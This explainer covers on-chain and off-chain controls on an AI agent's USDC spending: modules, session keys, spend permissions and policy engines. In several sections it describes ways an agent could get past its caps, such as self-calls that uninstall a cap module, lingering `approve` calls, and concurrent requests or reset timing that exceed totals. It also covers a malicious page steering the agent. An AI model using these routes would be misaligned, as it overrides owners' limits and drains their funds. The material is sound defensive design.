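Many accounts have a small core and get their other features from modules, separate contracts that an owner can add and remove. Ethereum's *ERC-7579* defines how accounts and modules interact, so a module from one developer can work with another developer's account.

A validator is a module that checks operations during validation, so it can identify the agent's key and reject a payment above the cap before the account owes any fee. But it checks only the operations that the account passes to it. A second validator, for the owner's key, would approve payments without applying the agent's cap.

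An executor can make the account act without a new signature for each payment, so an owner might install one to pay a monthly subscription. The executor calls the account directly, so no validator checks the payment. An executor can enforce its own spending limit, but if the agent can trigger one that has no limit, the agent can spend more than the validator's cap allows.

A hook runs before and after the account acts, whether the request came from a validator's approval or from an executor. This makes it the best place for a limit that should apply to every key. Before a payment, a hook could record the account's balance, say 5,000 USDC. Afterwards it could check the new balance and cancel the whole operation if the balance had fallen too far, without interpreting the instructions. The account would still pay the fee for the cancelled operation.

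However, comparing balances misses calls to `approve`, because an approval doesn't change the balance and the later withdrawal happens in the USDC contract, without running the account's hooks. To prevent this, a hook has to check for approvals too. Some accounts don't support hooks, because ERC-7579 makes them optional. OpenZeppelin's *Account Modules* describes a basic account and a separate version with hooks.

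Signed messages can also bypass a hook. A standard called ERC-1271 lets another contract check whether a smart-contract account approves a message. If a token contract accepts this check in place of an ordinary signature, someone can use the message to move the account's tokens, much as an x402 seller collects a signed payment. The account only confirms or rejects the message, so its hooks don't run. ERC-7579 also forbids validators to record anything during the check, so they can't add such payments to a daily total. An owner who wants a reliable daily cap may have to stop the agent's key from approving messages, which would rule out some x402 payments.

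### Whoever can change the modules can change the limit

An owner adds and removes modules by calling two functions on the account. ERC-7579 requires the account to control who may call these functions but lets the developer decide how. An agent that can call them can remove its own spending cap and then spend everything, even if the cap has no flaws.

An agent might remove its spending cap indirectly, by having the account call itself. Accounts can usually do this, and the functions that install and remove modules often accept such calls. If the agent's validator checks the amounts of USDC transfers but lets other calls through, the agent can use a self-call to uninstall the cap. The validator should therefore reject any call to the account or to the modules that hold its settings. It should also reject "delegatecalls", which run another contract's code as if it were the account's own and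 can overwrite the account's storage, including its list of modules.

Modules can also endanger the owner. Removing a module involves calling a function in the module itself, and a malicious module can make that function fail to block its removal. A malicious hook can make every payment fail, locking the owner out of the money. An owner who installs a hook to restrain an agent is therefore trusting the hook's developer with the whole account.

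### Adding code to an ordinary account

Many people already have a plain account and don't want to move to a new address. *EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024), which Ethereum introduced in May 2025, lets an existing address run contract code. The holder of the private key signs an authorisation that names a contract, and the network stores a pointer to that contract in the account. When anyone calls the account, the contract's code runs and can spend the account's money.

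The pointer to the code stays in place until the key holder signs a new authorisation. Blockworks and Trail of Bits both describe it as temporary, but that was true only of the first draft, which removed the code after each transaction. The owner can therefore set it up once, give the agent a second key and let the code limit that key for as long as needed. Buterin and colleagues intended this use and give the example of a key that may spend up to 1 percent of the balance per day.

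The original key is exempt from all these limits because its holder can replace or remove the code, or send ordinary transactions without running it. Ethereum's guidance for wallet developers gives the example of Safe, a contract account that can require several people to sign. Pointing a plain account to Safe's code doesn't make their signatures necessary, because the original key "retains full control over the account". Safe Foundation's *What is ERC-7702?* tells users to keep protecting the private key after signing the authorisation.

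Adding a cap this way does not protect the owner from an agent that already has the account's private key. The cap works only if the agent receives a new, limited key and has never had the old one. A new ERC-4337 account has no such leftover key, but its owner key must also be kept from the agent.

The draft proposal *EIP-7851* (Guo and Consigny, 2024) would let the account's code permanently disable the original key. The key could then no longer send transactions or choose new code, but some token contracts that check signatures themselves would still accept an approval signed with it.

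Thieves have used EIP-7702 heavily. *Who Swept My ETH?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 6.68 million valid authorisations on Ethereum between May 2025 and February 2026. About 70 percent pointed to "sweepers", contracts that forward incoming ether to an attacker. The attacker either tricks the owner into signing the authorisation or has already stolen the private key.

The 6.68 million authorisations came from 1.85 million accounts, so many accounts signed more than one. The researchers identified only 20,443 transactions in which a sweeper took ether, though their method counted only plain ether transfers and would have missed other thefts. The 70 percent figure therefore doesn't show what share of users lost money. More than 600,000 accounts had not promptly removed or replaced the malicious code, which suggests that many owners either didn't notice it or had abandoned the account.

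### What the owner has to trust

An on-chain limit depends on the account's code being correct. Trail of Bits compares a single bug in that code to a leaked private key. Its auditors encounter `execute` functions that anyone can call, which let a stranger empty the account without a signature. They also encounter signature checks that leave out the fee fields, which let a bundler raise its own payment and drain the account's ether.

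A subtler flaw affects owners who use one key for several accounts, such as a small one for the agent and a large one for savings. If the accounts check only that the owner signed the message, and the message doesn't name an account, a signature meant for the agent's account also works on the savings account. Both Trail of Bits and Cantina's *The Hidden Risks of ERC-4337* document this problem. Developers can prevent it by including the account's address and the blockchain's identifier in the signed message.

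Accounts that use EIP-7702 can be vulnerable while they are being set up. The new code starts with no settings, so it needs a setup call that names the owner. If the code accepts the first such call from anyone, an attacker who sees the authorisation can send one before the owner does and take control of the account.

The owner also relies on code that many accounts share. The EntryPoint must never pass instructions to an account whose validation failed, and a bug in it could affect every account that trusts it. Ethereum's developers concentrated the risk there so that auditors would have less to check in each account. Plain accounts that point to shared contracts under EIP-7702 face a similar risk. *EIP-7702 Phishing Attack* (2025) found that a handful of these contracts receive most authorisations.

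Audits reduce these risks but don't remove them. OpenZeppelin's *ERC-4337 Account Abstraction Incremental Audit* reports a medium-severity error in the standard's core code that could lead bundlers to restrict paymasters wrongly. OpenZeppelin had missed the error in its previous audit.

Even sound code may change later, because many accounts are proxies, small contracts that pass each call to a second contract containing the rules. Anyone who can replace the second contract can replace every rule, including the agent's limit. Ethereum's guidance recommends proxies because they make upgrades easy, yet its advice on phishing is never to point an account to one. For an account that an agent uses, the safer choices are code that nobody can change or a proxy that only the owner key can upgrade.

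These rules hold only if the blockchain runs the code as written. Many agents pay on cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, and on some of those a small group can upgrade the network's own contracts. The owner's limits on the agent then also depend on that group.

### How Solana does it

Solana, another blockchain that carries USDC, keeps programs and balances in separate accounts. Most tokens use a shared program that lets the owner of each balance appoint one delegate, who may spend up to a set amount. An agent can therefore hold a capped key without a wallet contract, but the cap doesn't restrict whom the agent pays or when.

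For stricter rules, a Solana program can control an address that has no private key and approve payments from it. Solana transactions can carry several signatures and specify a separate fee payer, so the agent can sign while someone else pays the fee, without a bundler, EntryPoint or paymaster. Ethereum's *ERC-8286* would adapt ERC-7579's modules to EIP-8141, a proposal to build smart-contract accounts into Ethereum's own transactions.

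Solana's wallet programs check their rules during ordinary execution. They can read the time and a price feed, so a daily cap in dollars is easier to write than on Ethereum. However, a refused payment that reaches a block still costs a fee. Solana programs are also upgradeable by default, so a wallet's owner has to find out who holds the upgrade key, or whether its holder has given it up.

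## Session keys and on-chain spending limits

A session key lets the research agent pay for data, within limits on actions, amounts and time, without giving it access to the owner key. Suppose the account holds 5,000 USDC and the session key lets the agent spend up to 50 USDC in each 24-hour period for 7 days. The agent can then spend at most 350 USDC, provided the cap covers everything the key can do.

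### From a new key to an expired one

The agent's software generates the session key as it would any private key and sends the owner only the matching address. That address doesn't need to hold money. MetaMask's developer guide *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* describes a "session account" that holds no tokens and exists only to request and use permissions.

The owner then signs a grant that names the agent's address and sets its limits. When the agent wants to pay, it signs with the session key, and the account's code, or another contract that the account trusts, compares the payment with the grant. The grant expires after 7 days. The session key can still sign after that, but its signatures no longer move money, and the owner doesn't have to send a transaction to end the agent's access.

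Someone has to set the expiry date, though. The default time range is unlimited in *Session Key Supported Permissions*, a guide from the wallet software company Alchemy. The sample values in Coinbase's *Create spend permission* include an end time of 281474976710655, the largest number that fits in the field, which corresponds to a date about nine million years away. A developer who copies that value creates a grant that lasts until someone revokes it.

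### Asking the owner for a grant

*ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines a command, `wallet_requestExecutionPermissions`, that an application can use to request a grant from the owner's wallet software in a common format. The research agent's request would name the blockchain, the owner's account and the agent's session address. It would also contain the permission, up to 50 USDC in each 24-hour period, and a rule that the permission expires in 7 days.

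The wallet shows the request to the owner, who approves or rejects it. If the request allows adjustments, the wallet may grant a smaller or larger amount than requested, so the agent's software has to read the granted limits in the reply. The reply also includes the address of the contract that will check the agent's payments and a block of data called the context, which the agent must attach to each payment as proof of the grant.

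The agent's side writes the request, so a manipulated agent could ask for 5,000 USDC a day. The owner has to catch this by reading the approval screen carefully. MetaMask tries to make this easier by showing the token, amount and period in plain words. Its browser extension won't sign the older kind of grant, in which the application writes the data itself. People can't read that data, and a grant without limits could expose the whole wallet.

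ERC-7715 (Isailovic et al.) requires wallets to enforce permissions correctly but doesn't specify how, and it acknowledges that users must trust the wallet's software. It also leaves most permission types to later standards. Two wallets can therefore both support ERC-7715 even if one of them can't grant a daily cap on USDC, so an application has to ask each wallet which types it supports.

ERC-7715 was still a draft in April 2026, although wallets had begun to use it. In November 2025, according to *ERC-7715 permissions*, an earlier version of MetaMask's guide, developers needed MetaMask Flask, a separate test version of the wallet, and the command had a different name. Regular MetaMask has supported ERC-7715 since version 13.23.0. TokenPocket, another wallet, explains how to use such grants in *Execute transactions with permissions*. The format may change again. In the forum thread *ERC-7715*,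 a developer who worked on MetaMask's first version reported problems that could hinder wider adoption and proposed changes to the draft.

### Paying with a delegation

Once the owner has approved the grant, the agent uses it through a second standard, ERC-7710 (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024). *ERC-7710* describes a delegation manager, a contract that the owner's account authorises to act on the account. The authority the owner gives the agent is called a delegation, and using it is called redeeming it.

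To buy the 10 USDC dataset, the agent calls the manager's `redeemDelegations` function from its session address. It supplies the context from the grant and the action it wants, which is a call to the USDC contract's `transfer` function with the seller's address and the amount. The manager checks that the delegation is valid and covers this action. It then calls the owner's account, which sends the 10 USDC directly to the seller.

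MetaMask's version of the manager checks limits with contracts called caveat enforcers. MetaMask's *Delegation* gives the example of a person who lets someone else spend up to 100 of her USDC. A spending-limit enforcer keeps a running total on the blockchain and cancels any payment that would exceed the limit.

The agent can redeem several delegations at once, but if one fails, the manager must cancel them all. Ethereum's *ERC-7710*, a later version of the same standard from July 2026, tells applications to simulate every redemption first, because the delegation may have expired or the owner may have revoked it. It also suggests that they consider "retry logic with escalating permission requests" after a refusal. That advice is risky for an AI agent because people readily approve repeated requests.

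ERC-7710 was also a draft in April 2026, and the July text still ends its security section with "Needs discussion". The proposal doesn't require any particular kind of limit. A manager that allows every call could offer the same function as one with strict caps, so an owner who knows only that a wallet supports ERC-7710 doesn't know what the agent can do.

### Coinbase's SpendPermission

Coinbase has a narrower design that only lets the agent withdraw tokens. Its contract, the SpendPermissionManager, becomes one of the owners of the account and can move the account's money for an approved spender. The grant is a record called a SpendPermission. For the research agent it would contain:

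| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| account | the owner's smart-contract account | whose money the agent may spend |
| spender | the agent's address | who may withdraw it |
| token | the USDC contract | the one token the grant covers |
| allowance | 50000000 | 50 USDC, in millionths |
| period | 86400 | 24 hours, in seconds |
| start | Monday, 09:00 | the first moment the grant is valid |
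| end | the next Monday, 09:00 | the moment it stops being valid |
| salt | a random number | distinguishes this grant from identical ones |
| extraData | empty | any further information |

The owner signs this record, but the signature doesn't have to go on the blockchain immediately. The agent's software can keep the signature and register it along with the first withdrawal, according to *Use Spend Permissions* from Base, the network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. An owner who checks the blockchain for active grants may therefore miss one that they have signed but the agent hasn't used.

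To withdraw 10 USDC, the agent calls the manager's `spend` function with the record and the amount. The manager first checks that the call comes from the spender's address, that the owner approved this exact record and that nobody has revoked it. The time must be no earlier than the start and must be before the end. The manager then looks up how much the agent has withdrawn in the current period and checks that

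amount already withdrawn + new amount ≤ allowance.

If the agent has already withdrawn 45 USDC that day, another 10 would bring the total to 55, so the manager rejects the withdrawal. If it has withdrawn 30, the total would be 40, so the manager records the new total and has the account transfer 10 USDC to the agent. Base's *getPermissionStatus* describes a function that returns how much remains and when the next period begins.

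If a developer prepares a withdrawal without specifying an amount, Base's software defaults to everything that remains of the period's allowance. With 50 USDC remaining, an agent that needs 10 but omits the amount would withdraw all 50.

The manager is one of the account's owners, so the whole account depends on it working correctly. Cantina's *Coinbase Spend Permissions Contract Audit* reports two critical flaws that could have let an attacker drain wallets through manipulated signature data. A 50 USDC cap would not have stopped the attacker, who would have bypassed the code that checked it. Coinbase fixed both flaws. Cantina's *Coinbase Spend Permissions ERC-6492 Audit*, another review of the contract, reports no critical flaws.

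### What the agent can do with the money

A SpendPermission limits how much the agent can withdraw but not what it does with the money. The manager sends the 10 USDC to the agent's own address, and the agent must then pay the seller in a separate transfer. If that address is a plain account, the agent could instead pay a different seller, buy another token or keep the money. An agent that withdrew 50 USDC every day and spent nothing would have 350 USDC after a week. Revoking the permission would stop further withdrawals but wouldn't return any of that money.

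Coinbase chose this design to limit the agent's power over the owner's account. According to the *Spend Permissions* repository, the manager can't make arbitrary calls from the account. The agent therefore can't use it to remove a module, for example, or let a stranger withdraw tokens. The withdrawals also don't go through the EntryPoint, so no paymaster can charge the owner's account for fees.

A session key that works inside the account can also have limits on its actions. *TIP-1011*, a specification from the payments blockchain Tempo, lets an owner list the contracts a key may call and the functions it may use on each. For token transfers and approvals, the owner can list the permitted recipients, so a key could be limited to calling `transfer` on one token to pay one seller. The blockchain checks every call in a transaction before carrying out any of them, so one forbidden call blocks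 the whole transaction.

A list of approved sellers is safe but restrictive for the research agent. It works if the agent buys from the same five sellers all week. If the agent's job is to find new datasets, the owner would have to approve each new seller. A SpendPermission would then be more practical, with a lower cap because the agent could choose its own sellers.

Coinbase partly addresses this with SpendRouter, a contract that takes the place of the spender. The permission's extraData field sets the only address that can call the router and the only recipient it can forward money to, so the agent can't change either without a new signature from the owner. Cantina's *Coinbase*, an audit of the router, reported only minor findings. The repository listed two audits in March 2026 but still gave the contract's address as "TBD" in May. Because each permission allows only one recipient, the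 router suits a monthly subscription better than an agent that buys from different sellers. Base's *Charge on a schedule* describes a similar arrangement for repeated charges, in which the spender is a contract that collects payments.

### The most a stolen or faulty key can cost

With a cap of 50 USDC per 24 hours, an attacker can take more than 50 USDC within 24 hours by spending both before and after a reset. The contract resets the agent's allowance at fixed 24-hour intervals, counted from the start of the grant.

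Measure time from the start of the grant and let *p* be the length of a period. If someone misuses the key from time *t₀* until a revocation takes effect at time *t₁*, the misuse touches

n = ⌊t₁/p⌋ − ⌊t₀/p⌋ + 1

periods, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The loss is at most 50*n* USDC, or the account's balance if that is smaller.

Suppose an attacker gets the key at hour 20 and the owner's revocation takes effect at hour 26. Dividing each hour by 24 and rounding down gives 0 and 1, so *n* is 2 and the attacker can take 100 USDC in six hours. The attacker could take the same amount in two withdrawals a minute apart, one just before hour 24 and one just after. If the agent had already spent 30 USDC in the first period, the attacker could take only 70 USDC, the remaining 20 from that period and 50 from the next.

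The limit for the whole week is 7 × 50 = 350 USDC. The grant expires at hour 168, so an eighth period never begins. If the owner had set the expiry an hour later, the agent could have spent another 50 USDC in that hour.

Shorter periods reduce the loss but can block legitimate purchases. Spreading 50 USDC evenly over 24 hours gives an hourly cap of about 2.08 USDC. The attack from hour 20 to hour 26 touches seven hourly periods, so it would cost at most about 14.60 USDC, but the agent could never buy a dataset for 10 USDC. An hourly cap of 10 USDC would allow that purchase. If the owner also kept the daily cap of 50 USDC, the same attack would cost at most 70 USDC, compared with 100 under the daily cap alone.

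To combine caps like this, the same code has to check each payment against both, for example with two caveat enforcers on one delegation. If the owner signs two SpendPermissions instead, the agent can choose which one to use, so the second adds to what it can spend.

MetaMask also has "streaming" limits, under which the allowance grows continuously instead of resetting. At 50 USDC a day, six hours add only 12.50 USDC, and there is no reset for an attacker to exploit. But unused allowance can build up, so an agent that had spent nothing for three days could spend 150 USDC at once, unless the limit also capped the accumulated amount.

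### Forty agents on one account

If the owner gives forty research agents the same grant on the same 5,000 USDC account, together they can spend 40 × 50 = 2,000 USDC per period. After two periods, 1,000 USDC is left, which twenty of the agents can take at the start of the third. If they begin just before the first period ends, they can empty the account in little more than 24 hours without any agent exceeding its own limit.

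Forty copies of the same agent could all read the same malicious page or receive the same faulty update, though forty unrelated mistakes in two days are unlikely. To keep total spending at 50 USDC a day, the owner could cut each agent's cap to 1.25 USDC, but that is too little to buy a dataset. A better solution is a cap on the whole account, checked by a hook that runs whichever key is used.

A single agent can hold several grants. According to MetaMask's *Allowance exceeded*, its enforcers keep a separate total for each delegation, identified by a hash of its contents. If the owner renews a grant with the same limits but a new salt, the new delegation starts with a fresh allowance. If the old grant is still valid, the agent can use both and spend a combined 100 USDC a day. With the same salt, both delegations would share one total, and the renewed one might fail on its first payment because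 the agent had already used up the allowance. MetaMask therefore recommends a new salt, which avoids this error but makes it important to revoke the old grant.

Tempo avoids one version of this problem by allowing only one limit per key and token. However, changing that limit resets the remaining allowance to the new limit without starting a new period. If an agent has spent its 50 USDC for the day and the owner lowers the cap to 40, the agent can immediately spend another 40, bringing that day's total to up to 90 USDC.

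ERC-7715 includes a command that lists all the permissions a wallet has granted and not yet revoked. An owner should add up the caps on that list before signing another grant. The list may omit permissions the owner granted outside that wallet.

### What each kind of limit leaves open

Most session keys combine several limits, because each restricts a different part of a payment.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open | How a designer can close the gap |
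|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | how much of one token the key can spend, per period or in total | other tokens, network fees, changes in price, other grants | deny unlisted tokens, cap fees, add a cap for the whole account |
| Payee | who receives the money directly | whether the payee delivers anything, and recipients named in other kinds of call | permit only plain transfers to listed payees and keep each payment small |
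| Contract | which programs the key can call | every function of those programs, including approvals | list the permitted functions too |
| Function | which operations the key can perform | the details of each call, such as recipient, amount or price | check those details, or compare balances before and after |
| Expiry | how long the key can act | everything it does before then, and any approvals it leaves behind | use short grants and forbid or cancel approvals |

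Limiting which contracts and functions an agent can call may not limit who receives the money. If an owner lets the agent call only `transfer` on the USDC contract, the agent can still send all 5,000 USDC to anyone. Tempo added its recipient lists for this reason. The lists work only for two kinds of transfer and for approvals, because the blockchain checks only the first address in the call. If the key can also use an exchange, the lists don't restrict who receives the purchased tokens.

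An attacker could also issue a worthless token, offer it for sale on a permitted exchange and persuade the agent to spend 50 USDC on it every day. Each purchase would use an approved contract and function and stay within the amount cap. A rule could require the account to receive a minimum amount of a token on an approved list in return. A similar rule wouldn't work for a dataset, because the blockchain has no way to measure the file's quality.

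Network fees are easy to forget because they don't appear as a payment to anyone. Alchemy warns that without a limit on fees, someone who steals a session key can drain the account's ether by setting very high fees, and may be able to collect them by submitting the operations as a bundler. Alchemy recommends capping fees or requiring a specific paymaster to pay them. It counts the highest fee an operation could incur toward the cap, not the fee finally paid, so an honest agent may reach the cap early.

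Default settings can also mislead developers. In Alchemy's system, a new key can call no contracts and spend no ether, but it has no cap on tokens such as USDC. A developer who permits the USDC contract and forgets to set a cap has apparently given the key access to the account's whole USDC balance. One of Alchemy's code examples lets a key call any contract for an hour and caps its ether spending at a tiny amount, but sets no limit for other tokens.

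### Caps count tokens, not value

The manager measures spending in tokens, not dollars. This matters little for USDC as long as it stays close to one dollar. But a cap of 0.02 ether per day is worth $40 when ether costs $2,000 and $80 if the price doubles. In the ERC-7715 forum thread, one participant asked how to update permissions when prices change so much. The draft has no specific command for updating an existing permission, so the owner has to grant a new one and revoke the old one.

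A weekly grant lets the owner adjust the cap regularly. Pricing each payment in dollars would be more precise, but the account would have to rely on a price feed, and someone who could lower the reported price could make a large payment look small. For an agent that only buys data, the simplest option is to give it only USDC.

Unit errors can be far more expensive than price changes. A developer who writes 50 USDC with ether's 18 decimal places instead of USDC's 6 sets a cap of 50 trillion USDC. The contract would accept the number, and the owner might not notice until the agent had overspent.

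### Approvals that outlast the key

The agent can also use its session key to give someone else access that outlasts the key. Suppose the key may call any function of the USDC contract. On the sixth day, a malicious page persuades the agent to call `approve` and let the attacker's address withdraw 5,000 USDC. The key expires on the seventh day, but the approval remains valid, and the attacker withdraws the money in the third week.

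The attacker withdraws through the USDC contract, where the session key's expiry date and daily cap don't apply. Revoking the session key on the seventh day wouldn't help either. The owner would have to find the approval and set it to zero.

The safest rule is to forbid approvals. An agent that only pays sellers doesn't need them, but many exchanges require them because they collect the tokens a customer is selling directly from the customer's account. If the agent trades on such an exchange, the designer can limit approvals to a listed exchange, as Tempo's recipient lists allow, and count the approved amount against the cap as if the agent had spent it. The account can also approve the exact amount, make the trade and cancel any remaining approval in one transaction.

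An agent that spends through Coinbase's SpendPermission can't create approvals on the owner's account, because the manager contract only makes transfers for it. The agent can still approve withdrawals from its own address, but these are limited to money it has taken from the owner's account or takes later.

### A separate account for the agent

Under all these limits, the agent still has some access to an account that holds much more than the agent needs. Ethereum's proposed ERC-8199 would standardise the alternative, a separate smart-contract account that holds only as much as the owner is willing to let the agent lose. The owner can withdraw the money or remove the agent at any time, but the agent's account has no rights over the owner's.

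According to the proposal, session keys on the owner's main account are risky because agents may find ways around their permissions. A strict list of permitted actions reduces this risk but limits what the agent can do. In a separate account, the agent can have more freedom because even a complete failure of the rules can't affect the owner's other money.

If the owner puts 350 USDC into a separate account for the agent and keeps 4,650 in the main one, the worst loss over the week is the same as under the daily cap. The loss could happen much faster, because a manipulated agent could spend all 350 USDC in the first minute, whereas a cap of 50 a day would give the owner time to notice. But a missing fee limit, a wrong unit or a forgotten approval could expose only 350 USDC in the separate account, compared with the full 5,000 in a shared one.

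ERC-8199 gives each agent's key a start and an end time and lets the owner attach "checkers", contracts that inspect the agent's actions before and after they run. One checker could enforce a daily spending cap, and another could reject any trade that leaves the account with too little USDC. Checkers are optional, and the proposal recommends that they list permitted actions rather than forbidden ones.

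The separation lasts only if the agent's account can't draw on the main one. ERC-8199 therefore advises owners to send money to the agent rather than approve withdrawals by it. Base offers smaller accounts, called Sub Accounts, that can refill from the main account through spend permissions, optionally without asking the owner. This is more convenient because the agent is less likely to run out of money while the owner is unavailable, but the owner can lose up to the permission's limit, however little the Sub Account holds.

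ERC-8199 also lets several agents share one account, but separate accounts would limit the loss from a single faulty agent. If an owner split 5,000 USDC equally among forty agents, each with its own account, one faulty agent could lose at most 125 USDC. The owner would have to pay to set up each account, and some agents would run out of money while others had some to spare. If the agents were all copies of one manipulated agent, they could still lose the full 5,000 USDC, so the owner would do better to fund each account for a day or two at a time.

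Refilling an account is dangerous if an attacker has tricked the agent into approving withdrawals, because the approval remains after the account is empty and the attacker can take the next deposit as soon as it arrives. After a suspicious loss, the owner should move any remaining money out and open a new account for the agent instead of topping up the old one.

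## Policy engines and who may change their rules

A policy engine is ordinary software that runs outside the blockchain and checks each proposed transaction against the owner's rules before the private key is used to sign it. Because it runs outside the blockchain, it can prompt the owner to decide whether a new seller looks trustworthy. Code in a smart-contract account can count tokens and compare addresses, but it can't consult the owner in this way. A policy engine can protect a plain account as well as a smart-contract account, provided that nobody can sign with a copy of the key elsewhere.

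An engine computes a function with three possible results:

decision(transaction, requester, past spending) = allow, deny or ask a person.

A policy engine applies the owner's rules to each transaction. It checks the requester, which is the credential that sent the transaction for signing, and its own record of past spending. Many engines also check the time. Anyone who can edit the rules or the spending record can therefore change the result without changing the transaction.

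### One request from arrival to signature

Suppose the research agent has a wallet with Privy and needs to pay a seller 10 USDC. Its software sends Privy an unsigned transaction to sign. According to Privy's *Overview* of its policies, the engine first selects the rules that apply to this type of request. If the wallet's policy has no rule for signing transactions, the engine denies the request at once.

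The engine then reads the seller and the amount from the transaction's data field. To do this it needs an ABI, a description of the contract's functions and their arguments, which the developer supplies with the rule. Privy doesn't convert units, so a developer who wants to cap payments at 20 USDC has to write 20000000.

Next, the engine tests the rules. A rule has conditions and an action, such as "if the contract is USDC and the seller is on this list, allow". The action applies only if every condition is true. If the result is "allow", Privy's enclave signs the transaction.

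Privy runs most of these checks inside the enclave too. But limiting the size of transfers requires simulating the transaction, which Privy does on its ordinary servers. An attacker who controlled only those servers might therefore get around a size limit but not a list of payees.

Privy's rules can only allow or deny a request. Fireblocks, whose customers are mostly companies, adds "approved by" as an action. Fireblocks' *How Policies work* gives the example of a trader who asks to send $500,000 in Bitcoin. The engine skips one rule that covers only managers and another that covers only transfers above $1 million. The third rule matches, so the request goes to the head of trading, and the trader can sign once that person approves.

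### When two rules disagree

Fireblocks reads its rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches. Suppose one rule requires one approval for transfers above $1 million and another requires two approvals above $10 million. If the $1 million rule is higher in the list, a $20 million transfer needs only one approval. Coinbase's developer platform also stops at the first match.

At Privy the order of the rules doesn't matter, because a single "deny" overrides any number of "allows". Turnkey's *Policy overview* describes the same principle, except that a group of administrators, the root quorum, can take any action regardless of the rules. The payments company Ripple requires a transaction to pass every policy that matches it, and rejects a failing transaction before any approver sees it.

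Suppose an owner allows payments of up to 20 USDC to anyone and later adds a rule that blocks a known scammer. On a first-match engine, the new rule does nothing if the owner puts it below the old one. On Privy or Turnkey, it works in any position. First-match engines make exceptions easier, since an owner can put a rule that allows one trusted contract above a rule that blocks the rest.

Privy, Turnkey, Fireblocks and Coinbase all refuse a transaction that no rule covers. The wallet company Fordefi explains that this is safer than allowing such transactions by default, because the owner would then have to think of every bad transaction in advance. Allowing them is especially risky with an AI agent, which may try kinds of transactions that the owner has never heard of.

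### When the engine misreads a transaction

A rule about payees works only if the engine can identify the payee. On Solana, Turnkey detects transfers that a transaction makes directly but not those that another program makes while the transaction runs. Some Solana transactions also take addresses from a table stored on the blockchain. Turnkey shows a placeholder instead of looking up these addresses, so a rule that blocks a particular address won't match it there.

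An agent can also ask for a signature on raw bytes. Those bytes might be an EIP-7702 authorisation that lets an attacker's code control the account. Turnkey warns that no policy can prevent this if a key may sign raw bytes in certain encodings. It advises owners to permit only structured messages, which the engine can read, or to use a separate key for anything else.

A mistake in a "deny" rule matters more than one in an "allow" rule. Turnkey's engine skips any rule that refers to a field the request doesn't contain. Skipping an "allow" rule blocks a legitimate payment, which the owner soon hears about, but skipping a "deny" rule lets the transaction through if another rule allows it, and the owner may never find out. Writing an address in lower case where Turnkey expects mixed case has the same effect, because the two never match. Owners are therefore safer relying on narrow "allow" rules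 and using "deny" rules as a second check.

### Running totals

To enforce a daily cap, the engine has to keep a record of earlier payments. Privy's *Stateful policies* describes an engine that adds up a chosen field, such as the amount of each USDC transfer, over a period of 1 to 72 hours. Before signing, the engine adds the new amount to the total. With a cap of 100 USDC, a wallet that has spent 90 can't send another 15.

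Privy uses a rolling period that always covers the most recent 24 hours. With a cap of 50 USDC, an attacker who has access for six hours should get at most 50 USDC, compared with 100 under Coinbase's SpendPermission, where the attacker can spend the full cap just before a fixed reset and again just after it.

However, Privy updates the total only after it signs, so several requests that arrive together may all see the old total. If *k* requests for *m* USDC each arrive at once, spending can reach

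cap + (*k* − 1) × *m*.

Suppose the agent has spent 40 USDC of its 50 USDC limit and sends twenty requests for 10 USDC at once. Each request alone would bring the total to exactly 50, so all twenty could pass, and the agent would have spent 240 USDC. Privy says it designed these totals for "disaster prevention" and recommends also limiting the size of each transaction and the rate of requests. Both limits help because they reduce *m* and *k*.

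The total can also miss payments. If the engine can't decode a transfer with the ABI the developer supplied, it counts the amount as zero. In its guide to building a 24-hour cap, Privy warns that transactions it both signs and submits don't count either, since the totals cover only two types of signing request. The signed messages that agents use for x402 payments are neither type, so a developer who adds a rule to permit them can limit the amount in each message but can't count it towards the daily cap.

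### A policy for the research agent

The owner of the research agent wants it to spend up to 50 USDC in any 24 hours. Payments of up to 20 USDC to familiar sellers should go through automatically. The owner wants to see everything else that fits within the cap. In plain pseudocode, with rules tested from top to bottom, the policy could be:

```
decide(transaction, requester, past spending):

1  if the requester is not the research agent        -> deny
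2  if the engine cannot decode the transaction       -> deny
3  if it is not a single USDC "transfer"             -> deny
4  if USDC signed for in the last 24 hours
      + this amount > 50                             -> deny
5  if the payee is not on the seller list            -> ask the owner
6  if this amount > 20                               -> ask the owner
7  otherwise                                         -> allow
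```

The agent has spent 25 USDC in the last 24 hours and asks to pay a seller another 10 USDC. The engine recognises the agent's credential, decodes a single USDC transfer and computes a new 24-hour total of 35 USDC. Rule 7 allows the payment because the seller is on the list and the amount is small.

An hour later, after reading a malicious page, the agent tries to send a "refundable deposit" of 2,000 USDC. The request passes the first three rules because it comes from the right agent and is an ordinary transfer. Rule 4 denies the request because it would bring the total to 2,035 USDC. The owner isn't asked to approve it, so the attacker can't persuade them with a plausible explanation.

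The agent then finds a better dataset for 12 USDC from a seller it has never used. The total would be 47 USDC, which is within the cap, but rule 5 sends the request to the owner. If the owner approves, the engine should check rule 4 again before signing, because the agent may have spent the rest of its allowance in the meantime.

An attacker who knew these rules would ask for 12 USDC instead of 2,000. The owner would see a small payment to an unfamiliar address, just like the dataset purchase. The policy limits the loss if the owner confuses the two, but it doesn't help the owner identify the honest seller.

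Rule 3 also blocks x402 payments, because they are signed messages, not transfers. To permit them, the owner would need another rule that reads the payee and amount in each message, and an engine that adds these amounts to the total.

### The eight checks of AESP

*Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol* (AESP; Wang, 2026) sets out a longer list of rules. It proposes a way to control how agents spend, and its code is open source. Its engine makes eight checks in a fixed order. The right-hand column gives the values Wang chose for a planned test.

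| Check | Value in the planned test |
|---|---|
| 1. Amount of this transaction | at most 100 |
| 2. Time of day | 09:00 to 21:00 |
| 3. Payee | on a list of 10 addresses |
| 4. Blockchain | on a list of 3 |
| 5. Method, the type of operation | on a list of 4 |
| 6. First payment | a person reviews it |
| 7. Balance left afterwards | at least 10 |
| 8. Budget | 500 a day, 2,000 a week, 5,000 a month |

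The sixth check is weaker than it sounds because it tests whether the agent has ever made a successful payment under this policy, not whether it has paid this seller before. After one successful payment, a payment to a new seller would pass this check. The list of payees then has to block it, but the engine skips that check if the list is empty.

If an agent has several policies, a transaction needs to pass only one of them. This makes it easy to grant a separate allowance for each supplier, but a generous policy that the owner has forgotten about lets through transactions that a strict one would block. At Ripple, the strict policy would take precedence.

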